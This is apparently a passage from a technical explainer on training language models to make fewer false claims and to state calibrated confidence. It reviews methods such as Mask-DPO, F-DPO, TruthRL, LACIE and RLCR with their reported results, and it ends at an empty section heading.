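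This is probably because the documents supply details the model hasn't learned. The chosen answers are more specific than the rejected ones, and the model can become more specific without learning more facts. It learns to write as if it had the document. Similarly, in the RLCSD work, showing a model the solution changed its style more than its mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning carries a similar risk. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) reports that training on facts a model has learned poorly makes it answer wrongly even when it could have been right, while training on facts it has learned well improves accuracy.

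Labelling pairs by how they were constructed has a serious limit for factual accuracy. A developer can be almost certain that the chosen answers are truer and still train a model that makes up more facts. Factual pairs work better when the model being trained writes both answers under the same conditions and the label depends only on a fact check.

### Learning from sentences instead of whole answers

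Training on even a carefully checked pair can penalize true sentences or reward false ones, because most answers contain both. In the worked example, DPO would make the eight true claims in the long biography less likely along with the two false ones. If the long biography were instead paired with a worse one, DPO would make its two false claims more likely.

Mask-DPO uses a separate model to label every sentence as correct or incorrect. Only the correct sentences in the chosen answer and the incorrect sentences in the rejected answer count towards the DPO loss. If the rejected answer were a long biography with eight true sentences and two false ones, training would make the false sentences less likely without penalizing the true ones.

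Gu and colleagues trained on about 8,000 questions and tested on 177 questions about other topics. Two checkers rated the answers.

| Training | Share of correct sentences (ANAH-v2) | Share of true claims (FactScore) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| Tian and colleagues' method | 56.8% | 22.7% |
| DPO on the same pairs as Mask-DPO | 68.4% | 23.4% |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 25.6% |

The first checker, ANAH-v2, had also labeled the training data, so the policy may have learned some of its errors. Masking added nine points to ordinary DPO when scored by ANAH-v2 and two when scored by FactScore, which gives the safer estimate. On FactScore, the trained model made about as many true claims per answer as before (5.9) and fewer false ones (18.6, down from 21.3). It therefore improved on these questions mainly by making fewer false claims, while on biographies it also said much less.

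Adding new topics helped more than adding questions about old ones. Training on one question for each of 2,682 topics gave 69.0% correct sentences, compared with 65.0% for three questions on each of 894 topics. Gu and colleagues take this result and the gains on unseen topics as a sign that factual training reorganizes what a model knows. They also point out that the trained model stayed ahead, by 94.1% to 81.0%, when they picked the best of 256 answers.

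That is inconclusive, because a model that writes fewer doubtful sentences would keep its lead regardless of how many answers were sampled. The best of 16 answers from the untrained model was 73.4% correct, compared with 70.7% for a typical answer from the trained model. The untrained model could therefore already write accurate answers, and training may mostly have made them more common.

### Correcting the labels in existing pairs

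Checking every sentence of an answer is expensive, so F-DPO, the method Chaduvula and colleagues propose, needs only one label per answer, factual or not. GPT-4o mini supplies the labels for an existing preference dataset. When the chosen answer contains false information and the rejected one doesn't, F-DPO swaps the two. The developers also add false answers by having a model insert plausible errors into correct ones.

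The second change is to the loss. For pairs with one factual and one false answer, F-DPO subtracts a constant $\lambda$ from the difference in log-probability changes, so the policy must separate the two answers much further before the loss becomes small. The main experiments use $\lambda = 100$. With $\beta = 0.1$, ordinary DPO gives a pair only 5% of full weight once the policy has widened the gap in log-probability by 30, whereas F-DPO would still give it almost full weight. If both answers are factual or both are false, the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO, so the model still learns to prefer the more appealing of two false answers.

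The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4o mini scored below 5 out of 10 for accuracy.

| Model | Before | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

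F-DPO beat ordinary DPO on all seven models. Gemma 2 2B ended up slightly worse than before F-DPO training, although the paper claims consistent improvement. A larger concern is that GPT-4o mini both labeled the training pairs and judged the results, so part of the gain may reflect errors that GPT-4o mini misses. The gain was smaller on a test that didn't use this judge, with Qwen2.5 14B improving from 50.0% to 58.5% on TruthfulQA questions with one correct option.

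These error rates alone don't show whether a model became more accurate or just made fewer claims. An answer with three claims is less likely to contain an error than one with ten, so giving each answer a single label may well favor short answers. Chaduvula and colleagues found that helpfulness fell slightly for Qwen3 8B, the model whose error rate fell the most.

### Labels for single words

*BALTO* (2026) found that false content made up an average of 2.8% of the tokens in Qwen3 8B's answers to financial questions, or about eight tokens in a 300-token answer. Errors were still common across answers. A method that rejects the whole 300-token answer therefore penalizes about 292 other tokens along with the eight false ones.

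*Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*, by Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) at the University of Southern California, presents TOPL, a method that uses labels for individual tokens. A model first inserts errors into document summaries, for example by changing "November" to "October". Each token is then labeled bad if it belongs to an inserted error and good otherwise.

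TOPL trains the model to classify tokens rather than write them. It replaces the output layer, which normally predicts the next token, with a small classifier that predicts whether each token is good. Training adjusts the classifier and a small set of weights added to the earlier layers. Huang and colleagues then discard the classifier, restore the original output layer, and keep the added weights. They argue that the layers have learned to represent the difference between faithful and unfaithful text, and that this steers the model when it writes.

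The models summarized documents from 11 datasets that they had not trained on. Another model scored how well the source document supported each summary sentence, from 0 to 100%.

| Training on the same data | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 85.1% | 85.6% | 82.2% |
| DPO | 84.7% | 85.6% | 81.2% |
| Classifier for whole summaries | 84.3% | 81.4% | 81.6% |
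| TOPL | 87.3% | 86.2% | 84.0% |

TOPL gained about two points on Qwen and Gemma but less than one on Llama, where another token-level method did slightly better (86.6%). On new documents from the training dataset, Gemma scored lower with TOPL (81.2%) than with DPO (84.8%). DPO did no better than supervised fine-tuning on the 11 new datasets, which is also relevant to the idea of making pairs by deliberately damaging good answers.

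On Qwen and Gemma, TOPL's summaries contained fewer unsupported statements but slightly more sentences than the untrained models' summaries, so brevity doesn't explain these gains. Training on good tokens alone did clearly worse than training on a similar number of tokens with both labels, so the contrast also mattered.

Qwen3 8B improved on the untrained model even when Huang and colleagues assigned the labels at random, so part of its gain was unrelated to accuracy. The other two models got much worse with random labels. The scores also measure agreement with a document given to the model, which is easier to train than recalling facts from memory. TOPL also worked for translation, but only after separate training on translation errors, so this result doesn't show whether a model trained on summaries keeps its other skills.

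### Rewarding accuracy directly

Reinforcement learning can train a model without pairs by fact-checking each new answer and using the result as the reward. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) explains why this is harder than in mathematics. Methods that split a long answer into claims and search for evidence on each are too slow to run during training. A judge model that doesn't use evidence is faster but makes factual errors.

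*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a reward that an answer gets only if retrieved documents reveal no errors in it. In the worked example, the short biography would get the full reward and the long one would get nothing, as would a biography with ten false claims. If every claim has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, an answer with three claims is free of errors 73% of the time and one with ten claims only 35% of the time. The reward therefore favors short answers more strongly than a reward based on the share of true claims would. The method's KL penalty works against this by discouraging the model from dropping most of the content.

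*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses omissions through the reward itself, which credits both truthful claims and coverage of facts that the original model was shown to have learned. Developers prepare a checklist of these facts beforehand, which avoids the slow search during training and avoids asking the model for facts it never learned. The table applies these ideas to the two biographies, assuming that the model has learned 12 relevant facts. The last row multiplies truth by coverage, which is a simple way to combine them but not the paper's formula.

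| Reward | 8 of 10 claims true | 3 of 3 claims true | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of true claims | 0.80 | 1.00 | Undefined |
| Number of true claims | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| No error in the whole answer | 0 | 1 | 1, unless another rule excludes it |
| Share true × share of known facts covered | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0 |

Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before the answer. If only the final answer is rewarded, a model can get full reward for a right answer that it reached through false statements. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) proposes also rewarding each reasoning sentence that the evidence supports.

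### When a model declines to answer

Declining to answer is often the right choice, but it can make gains look larger than they are. For example, a model might answer 100 questions and get 60 right and 40 wrong. After training, it declines 40 of them, gets 50 right and 10 wrong. Its accuracy on attempted questions rises from 60% to 83%, and it makes a quarter as many errors, but it also gives ten fewer right answers. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful an error is.

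Now suppose the model declines half the questions at random. It gets 30 right and 20 wrong. Its errors have halved, although it has learned nothing about which answers to trust. The number of errors alone can't distinguish this from real progress, so a fair test has to report right, wrong and declined answers separately.

*TruthRL* (2025) shows that the reward strongly influences whether a model answers or declines. When the reward only separated right answers from all other outputs, declining never earned the higher reward, even though a guess sometimes did, and the policy soon stopped declining almost entirely during training. *TruthRL* therefore gives −1 for a wrong answer, 0 for declining and a positive reward for a right answer.

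The policy is trained with GRPO. Suppose a right answer earns 1, and a group of eight responses has four right answers, two wrong ones and two that decline. The advantages are +0.90 for right answers, −1.51 for wrong ones and −0.30 for declining. This slightly discourages declining, because the model could have answered correctly. If the group instead has six wrong answers and two that decline, the advantages are −0.58 for wrong answers and +1.73 for declining, which strongly favors declining. With the two-level reward, all responses in the second group would earn the same reward, so the model would learn nothing from them.

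With three levels, the policy declined less over time on questions where at least one sampled answer was right, and more on questions where the reward favored declining. This is better than declining at random because the decision depends on whether the model can find the answer.

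## Training for calibrated confidence

A stated confidence, such as 60% or 90%, gives a reader more information than a simple choice between answering and declining, and helps them decide whether to check the answer. Ordinary preference training tends to push this confidence too high, partly because reward models score confident wording higher even when the answer is wrong. Developers can counter this with pairs that contrast confident and hesitant answers, but a label that records only which answer won doesn't show how high the confidence should be. Adding the Brier score to the reward provides that information. This brought the calibration error close to zero on one familiar task, but not on new ones.

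### Two kinds of confidence

Answer probability is the probability that a model assigns to its answer. In a multiple-choice test, researchers can read the probabilities of A, B, C and D directly. For free-form answers, or for models whose developers don't publish probabilities, researchers can estimate the answer probability by asking the same question several times and measuring how often the answers agree, as in the consistency check for factual claims.

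Stated confidence is the confidence a model expresses in its answer, such as "Confidence: 8" on a scale of 10, or "I'm fairly sure". The model generates it as separate tokens, so it need not match the answer probability. A model asked for the capital of Australia could answer Canberra in all ten samples and still write that it is 70% sure. Chatbot users normally see only the stated confidence.

### How preference training changes them

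Pretraining teaches a model to match how often each continuation occurs, which favors calibrated answer probabilities. RLHF favors the answer that the reward model scores highest. Suppose a starting model splits its probability 70% to 30% between two answers, and the likelier one is right 70% of the time. If the reward model scores the likelier answer 0.2 points higher and $\beta$ is 0.1, the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective multiplies that answer's odds by $e^{0.2/0.1}$, or about 7.4. The answer's probability rises to 95%, although it is still right only 70% of the time.

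OpenAI saw similar damage when it applied RLHF to GPT-4. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that RLHF also generally worsened the calibration of a 70B Llama model's answer probabilities. Stated confidence was better calibrated. They put about 2,800 questions to five chat models and compared three sources of confidence: the answer probability estimated from ten samples, the confidence stated with a single guess, and the confidence stated for the best of four guesses the model had to list. The table gives the ECE for each, in that order.

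| Model | TriviaQA (trivia) | SciQ (science exams) | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140, 0.068, 0.054 | 0.256, 0.234, 0.065 | 0.451, 0.389, 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078, 0.024, 0.041 | 0.219, 0.201, 0.056 | 0.445, 0.350, 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074, 0.049, 0.075 | 0.216, 0.265, 0.151 | 0.432, 0.440, 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089, 0.072, 0.072 | 0.181, 0.204, 0.048 | 0.409, 0.345, 0.274 |
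| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151, 0.071, 0.069 | 0.266, 0.196, 0.105 | 0.405, 0.386, 0.231 |

(The paper describes its ECE as an average of squared gaps, so these values are not directly comparable with those in later tables.)

Stated confidence had the lower error in 12 of 15 comparisons when models gave one guess, and in 14 of 15 when they gave four. Listing alternatives seems to reduce overconfidence, as it does in people. Reasoning step by step before stating a confidence did not help.

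Confidence with a lower ECE was not always more useful. After both were rescaled, Claude 1's sampled answer probabilities on TriviaQA had a better Brier score (0.117) than the confidence it stated with one guess (0.160), so they must have separated right answers from wrong ones better. The study also compared two ways of getting confidence from finished chat models, so it doesn't show that RLHF improved their stated confidence.

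Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, tested the answer probabilities of four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters after DPO or RLHF. On multiple-choice questions, the models' ECE ranged from 0.14 to 0.20. This range is not typical of all models trained this way, because the researchers picked these four for their notably poor calibration, and the official Llama 3.1 8B did reasonably well in their tests.

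Xiao, Hou and colleagues attribute the overconfidence of preference-trained models to "preference collapse". If 70% of people prefer one of two answers, a policy that matched their preferences would give that answer 70% of the pair's combined probability. Preference training raises the share well above 70%. The effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not it is correct.

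Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On HotpotQA itself, accuracy rose from 40% to 63%, and the ECE of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.37. On six other datasets, accuracy hardly changed, and the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

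If a model states 100% confidence in every answer, its ECE equals its error rate. The trained model's ECE exactly matched its error rate, which was 37% on HotpotQA and 46% on the other datasets, so it must have stated almost complete confidence in practically every answer. The fall on HotpotQA therefore did not come from better judgment of which answers were right. The untrained model was already badly overconfident, and training removed what little variation there was in its confidence.

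### Why reward models favor confident wording

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, looked for the cause in the reward model. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" or "Confidence: 2" to answers from RewardBench, a test set of chosen and rejected answers. They then had reward models compare two copies of the same answer, one with a high confidence number and one with a low one. A reward model that judged only the answer would have rated both copies equally.

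The reward models consistently gave a higher score to the copy with the high number. This is reasonable for a good answer, but they did the same for answers that people had rejected. When the researchers put a low number on the chosen answer and a high number on the rejected one, the reward models scored the rejected answer higher much more often than before.

PPO then trains the policy on these scores. Leng and colleagues ran PPO on Llama 3 8B with an ordinary reward model and asked for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, the policy answered 10.5% correctly when it had to reply without showing its reasoning. Its ECE was 0.895. The two figures add up to 1, which means that the policy stated full confidence in every answer.

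PPO without confidence prompts had a milder effect. On most of Leng and colleagues' tests with Llama 3 8B, the PPO model had a lower ECE than the supervised fine-tuned model it started from, although they describe PPO as worsening calibration. Higher accuracy explains much of the drop in ECE. With step-by-step reasoning on GSM8K, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and the ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26, close to the error rate both times. On Mistral 7B, where accuracy changed little, the ECE barely moved. The evidence that reward models favor high confidence is therefore stronger than the evidence that ordinary PPO always worsens the ECE.

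### Pairs that differ only in stated confidence

The first repair, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on contrasted pairs. Each ordinary preference pair becomes four texts, because both the chosen and the rejected answer get a copy with high confidence and a copy with low confidence. The loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(\text{chosen, high})-r(\text{chosen, low})\big)-\log\sigma\big(r(\text{rejected, low})-r(\text{rejected, high})\big)$$

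For a question about Australia's capital, the reward model learns to score "Canberra, confidence 9" above "Canberra, confidence 2", and "Sydney, confidence 1" above "Sydney, confidence 8". Unlike most contrasted pairs, the two texts in each comparison differ only in the confidence number, so the reward model can't use length, style or tone to tell which one is preferred.

The labels can be mistaken because they rely on the original preferences, and whether an answer was chosen or rejected doesn't always match whether it is correct. When the data included scores, Leng and colleagues therefore kept mainly pairs with a large difference in quality. In mathematics, they wanted to avoid pairs in which both answers reach the same solution by different routes, since it would make no sense to reward doubt about one of them.

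The second repair, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and corrects its score during PPO. It removes the confidence statement, scores the bare answer, and compares this score $\hat r$ with a running average $m$ of recent scores. With the stated confidence $s$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the corrected reward is

$$\hat r+2(\hat r-m)(s-0.5)$$

If the policy outputs a confidence of 0.9, an answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8 points, and one that scores one point below average loses 0.8.

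The next table shows results for answers given without reasoning. It includes the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

| Training | Llama 3 8B, SciQ: ECE, AUROC | Llama 3 8B, CommonsenseQA: ECE, AUROC | Mistral 7B, SciQ: ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
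| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.093, 0.61 | 0.208, 0.59 | 0.095, 0.59 |
| PPO | 0.068, 0.65 | 0.173, 0.58 | 0.097, 0.55 |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 0.096, 0.50 | 0.222, 0.51 | 0.112, 0.54 |
| PPO-M | 0.027, 0.61 | 0.121, 0.56 | 0.011, 0.51 |
| PPO-C | 0.032, 0.59 | 0.046, 0.58 | 0.040, 0.58 |

Both repairs reduced the ECE in all three columns, by more than half in most cases. But neither made the confidence much more informative. Mistral with PPO-M had an almost perfect ECE of 0.011 on SciQ and an AUROC of 0.51, so its confidence matched its accuracy on average but barely helped to identify wrong answers. General quality stayed about the same. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, Llama 3 8B scored 8.00 after PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C.

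The same contrasts worked better with DPO. Leng and colleagues added the two confidence comparisons to the ordinary DPO loss and called the method CDPO. They applied it to a version of Mistral 7B already trained with DPO, and for comparison gave another copy of that model more ordinary DPO on the same dataset. These results are for answers with step-by-step reasoning.

| Training of Mistral 7B | GSM8K: ECE, AUROC | CommonsenseQA: ECE, AUROC | TruthfulQA: ECE, AUROC |
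|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.418, 0.53 | 0.185, 0.61 | 0.325, 0.63 |
| More DPO on the new data | 0.346, 0.60 | 0.092, 0.66 | 0.217, 0.62 |
| CDPO | 0.189, 0.72 | 0.068, 0.65 | 0.176, 0.69 |

On GSM8K, the AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.72, so confidence became useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The additional data alone accounted for part of the improvement, including most of the reduction in ECE on CommonsenseQA and TruthfulQA. CDPO was also slightly less accurate than the extra DPO on several tests.

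### LACIE: pairs judged by a listener

People infer confidence from more than numbers. An answer that begins "I remember seeing this in the theater" sounds well informed even when a model has made up the memory. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, therefore built pairs according to whether a listener would believe the answer:

1. Mistral 7B answers each of 10,000 trivia questions ten times and expresses its confidence in its own words.
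2. A program checks each answer against the known solution.
3. A second copy of Mistral 7B plays the listener. It sees the response with the answer itself blanked out, and estimates how likely it would be to accept it.
4. The listener accepts a response if this estimate is above 0.66, the median for the training data.
5. Responses to the same question form pairs according to a fixed order of outcomes.

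The best outcomes, ranked equally, are a right answer that the listener accepts and a wrong answer that it rejects. A right answer that the listener rejects ranks next, and a wrong answer that it accepts ranks last. This ranking therefore favors confident wording when the answer is right and hesitant wording when it is wrong. Blanking out the answer makes the listener judge by the wording instead of its own knowledge of trivia.

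This produced about 14,000 pairs for DPO. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also trained models on pairs ranked only by correctness, to find out what the listener adds. Each cell in the table gives the figures before training, after training on correctness alone, and after LACIE. The ECE and AUROC measure the listener's estimate, not a number the model states.

| Model | ECE | AUROC | Questions declined |
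|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.15, 0.16, 0.12 | 0.54, 0.58, 0.74 | 1%, 9%, 25% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.19, 0.24, 0.12 | 0.57, 0.63, 0.72 | 13%, 10%, 35% |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.27, 0.21, 0.14 | 0.53, 0.65, 0.80 | 13%, 12%, 33% |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 0.23, 0.11, 0.12 | 0.59, 0.71, 0.72 | 3%, 9%, 8% |
| Llama 3 70B, chat | 0.21, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.61, 0.58, 0.70 | 2%, 5%, 5% |

LACIE clearly improved the separation of right and wrong answers. On four of these five models, training with the listener improved it more than training on correctness alone, and on the chat version of Llama 3 8B the two did equally well. The ECE leaves out questions that a model declined, and the base models declined many more of them after LACIE, so their ECE before and after covers different sets of questions. The training answers included no examples of declining, so this increase was a side effect. Before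 LACIE, the base Mistral model was much less accurate on the questions it later declined than on the others, so it did not decline at random.

One question was which Michelle Pfeiffer film got a boost from the song "Gangsta's Paradise" (*Dangerous Minds*). Before training, Mistral confidently named *I'm Your Woman*. Afterwards, it guessed a Batman film and added that it wasn't too sure. Asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it correctly answered December, with the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." and a confidence of 100%.

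The gain also held for human listeners. Five people recruited online decided whether to accept trivia answers from Mistral before and after LACIE training. The analysis excluded questions whose answers they already knew.

| Mistral 7B | Right answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before LACIE | 31 | 6 | 32 of 42 |
| After LACIE | 30 | 7 | 17 of 41 |

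People accepted almost 50% fewer wrong answers and nearly as many right answers as before. The drop is statistically significant, but with five people and fewer than 80 questions per model, it's unclear how well it would hold with other users or topics.

On TruthfulQA, which was not used in training, the share of answers that a judge model rated truthful rose from 27% to 55%, compared with 39% for training on correctness alone. The share rated informative fell from 99% to 90%.

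### What a win-or-lose label leaves out

LACIE's listener either accepts or rejects an answer, and PPO-M's confidence pairs contrast only high confidence with low. Neither label shows whether a policy should state 70% or 90%. A simple calculation, not taken from these studies, illustrates why this matters.

Suppose a model answers a certain type of question correctly 70% of the time and can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. One version of each answer states a confidence of 0.7 and another states 0.9. The average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21 for the first version and 0.25 for the second.

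| Stated confidence | If the answer is right (70%) | If it is wrong (30%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

If a model's answers are right 70% of the time, stating 0.7 confidence gives a better expected Brier score than stating 0.9. But if developers score one answer at a time and label the version with the lower Brier score as chosen, they label the 0.9 version as chosen in the 70% of cases where the answer is right. Training on those labels favors overconfidence, even though each label comes from a good scoring rule. In DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is lowest when the odds of writing 0.9 instead of 0.7 have grown by a factor of $(0.7/0.3)^{10}$, or almost 5,000.

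The upward pressure on stated confidence continues past 0.9, because 0.99 is preferred to 0.9 by the same majority. On questions where the answer is right less than half the time, the lowest number is preferred in most comparisons. The labels therefore push every stated confidence towards 0 or 1. The reward in PPO-C has a similar weakness. Its correction is linear in $s$, so a policy earns the most by stating full confidence when its expected score is above average and zero confidence when it is below.

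The label doesn't record how much better the winner scored. A stated confidence of 0.9 scores 0.08 better than 0.7 when the answer is right and 0.32 worse when it is wrong. Averaging the scores over several answers before choosing a winner restores this information. 0.9 then wins only if more than 80% of the answers in the group are right. With groups of ten, 0.9 wins 15% of comparisons, 0.7 wins 62%, and 23% are ties. With groups of 100, 0.9 wins about 1%. Each group needs to contain answers to questions of about equal difficulty, for instance several answers to the same question, or the policy will learn one average confidence for everything.

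Using the score itself as the reward also solves the problem. Stating 0.9 still earns slightly more on most answers, but it loses much more on the rest, so stating 0.7 earns a higher reward on average.

### RLCR: rewarding the score itself

RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards) is the method that Damani and colleagues propose in place of the reward of 1 or 0. It uses no pairs. The policy reasons about a question, gives an answer, analyzes how uncertain the answer is, and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $c = 1$ for a right answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

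$$c-(q-c)^2$$

A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 receives a reward of 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence receives −0.81. If the policy is right with probability $p$ and states $p$ as its confidence, its expected reward is $p^2$. When $p = 0.7$, this is 0.49, compared with 0.45 if the policy overstates its confidence as 0.9. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the policy also gets a higher expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

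The second property depends on both the reward for correctness and the choice of scoring rule. If the reward were the Brier score alone, a policy could earn a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Adding the reward for correctness prevents this with the Brier score, but not with every scoring rule. With the logarithmic score, another common measure of forecasts, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn $0.5+\log 0.5$, or −0.19, on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty never exceeds 1.

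Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO, once on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and once on 15,000 mathematics problems. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA questions, so that the model often had good reason to be unsure. In the table's first group of rows, the familiar task is HotpotQA and the new-task results are averages over six other datasets. In the second group, the familiar tasks are three sets of mathematics problems and the new-task results are averages over five other datasets.

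| Training | Familiar tasks: accuracy, ECE | New tasks: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: none | 39.7%, 0.53 | 53.3%, 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: reward for correctness only | 63.0%, 0.37 | 53.9%, 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: the same, with a second model to predict correctness | 63.0%, 0.07 | 53.9%, 0.24 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1%, 0.03 | 56.2%, 0.21 |
| Mathematics: none | 56.1%, 0.39 | 47.8%, 0.45 |
| Mathematics: reward for correctness only | 72.9%, 0.26 | 52.5%, 0.49 |
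| Mathematics: the same, with a second model to predict correctness | 72.9%, 0.10 | 52.5%, 0.33 |
| Mathematics: RLCR | 72.7%, 0.10 | 50.9%, 0.25 |

Compared with the plain reward, RLCR lowered accuracy on familiar tasks by less than one point and greatly reduced the ECE. Its ECE was also at least as low as that of a second language model trained only to predict whether the first one's answers were right, an approach that takes much more computation. On familiar mathematics, however, the second model separated right from wrong answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67.

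On new tasks, the ECE of 0.21 was about half the untrained model's, but seven times the ECE on HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the error on new tasks is often still high, and that the trained model may state high confidence in two contradictory answers. For the model trained on mathematics, a short round of supervised fine-tuning before RLCR lowered the ECE on new tasks to 0.18, but accuracy on those tasks fell to 43.8%, below that of the untrained model.

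Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. When they asked the model trained for correctness alone to write one, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The confidence numbers can also help choose between answers. When the RLCR model answered a question several times, weighting each answer by its stated confidence gave higher accuracy than an ordinary majority vote.

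These experiments didn't compare RLCR with CDPO or LACIE on the same model and questions, so the figures don't show how much better RLCR is than training on pairs. RLCR and LACIE also need questions with known answers, while the methods of Leng and colleagues need only ordinary preferences and can therefore use open-ended prompts without a correct answer to check against.

### Repairs after training

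Developers can also correct confidence without changing how they train the policy. The simplest method is temperature scaling. It adjusts the probabilities $p_i$ of the possible answers with a single number, the temperature $T$:

$$\tilde p_i=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

If a model gives four options probabilities of 90%, 5%, 3% and 2%, a temperature of 2 lowers the first to 64% and raises the others. The order stays the same, so the model picks the same answer and its accuracy doesn't change. Developers choose the temperature that gives the best calibration on a set of questions with known answers.

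Tian and colleagues also applied temperature scaling to stated confidence. When GPT-4 gave one guess, scaling reduced the ECE from 0.350 to 0.156 on TruthfulQA and from 0.201 to 0.084 on SciQ, but increased it from 0.024 to 0.038 on TriviaQA, where calibration was already good. Scaling can't help a policy that always states 100% confidence, because it leaves 100% unchanged at any temperature. Developers would have to use that model's answer probabilities instead or retrain it.

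Xiao, Hou and colleagues compared temperature scaling with a short round of further training, which they call calibration-aware fine-tuning. They trained each of their four models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, with the correct letter as the target. The familiar test questions come from the same three datasets as the training questions, and the new ones come from ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

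| ECE on familiar, new questions | After DPO or RLHF | Temperature scaling | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tülu | 0.195, 0.121 | 0.113, 0.068 | 0.024, 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142, 0.085 | 0.060, 0.022 | 0.038, 0.033 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156, 0.133 | 0.067, 0.116 | 0.054, 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201, 0.132 | 0.080, 0.099 | 0.065, 0.042 |

Further training gave a lower ECE than temperature scaling on familiar questions for all four models, but temperature scaling did as well or better on new questions for two of them. The ECE in the table covers only the option each model picked. On a second measure, which covers the probabilities of all four options, temperature scaling did better on familiar questions for every model. Further training also raised accuracy on familiar questions by one to four points, which temperature scaling can't do. On average, GPT-4 rated the models'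 general answers about as highly after further training as before.

A second version of the training also teaches the model to predict the text of the questions and adds a penalty for calibration error. It raised the Tülu model's accuracy on familiar questions from 62% to 83%, but on new questions both this version and the simpler one reached 80%. Much of that gain is therefore probably specific to the three datasets.

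Training on the calibration penalty alone pushed the model towards random guessing, with an ECE close to zero and an accuracy of 25%. All of these tests used multiple-choice questions, and a model that is well calibrated when choosing among four options may still sound overconfident when it writes a paragraph.

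## TypeSafe's RLCD, a different method with the same acronym

In September 2026, TypeSafe AI released Jev, a model that returns choices, scores and yes-or-no probabilities instead of text. TypeSafe calls its training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions, or RLCD. It has no known connection to the earlier RLCD, in which Yang and colleagues used opposed prompts to make pairs of outputs. They did not measure calibration. TypeSafe has not published how its training works. Independent tests have found Jev's probabilities too extreme on some tasks and not extreme enough on others.

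### What Jev returns

A program sends Jev a text or other data, one or more questions, and the permitted answers. *What is Jev?* (Kumari, 2026) lists three types of question: choice, score and yes/no probability. For example, a program could send a customer's message and ask which department should handle it. Jev might give billing a probability of 0.91, technical support 0.07 and sales 0.02. The program can then forward the message if the top probability is high enough, and otherwise pass it to a person. Tang and Zheng (2026) call systems of this kind "typed decision models" in their paper *Typed Decision Models*.

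Jev is fast and cheap because it writes no text. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) gives response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds and a price of $0.042 per million input tokens. Diogo Almeida founded TypeSafe after working at OpenAI, where he co-wrote the InstructGPT paper.

Jev also returns a separate confidence value. According to Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, if the top one of $k$ options has probability $p$, this value is

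$$\frac{kp-1}{k-1}$$

For the customer's message, the confidence would be $(3 \times 0.91 - 1)/2$, or about 0.87. On a question with two options, a probability of 0.6 becomes a confidence of only 0.2. Developers should therefore compare accuracy with the probability rather than the confidence, although the two are nearly equal when there are many options.

### What TypeSafe has published about the training

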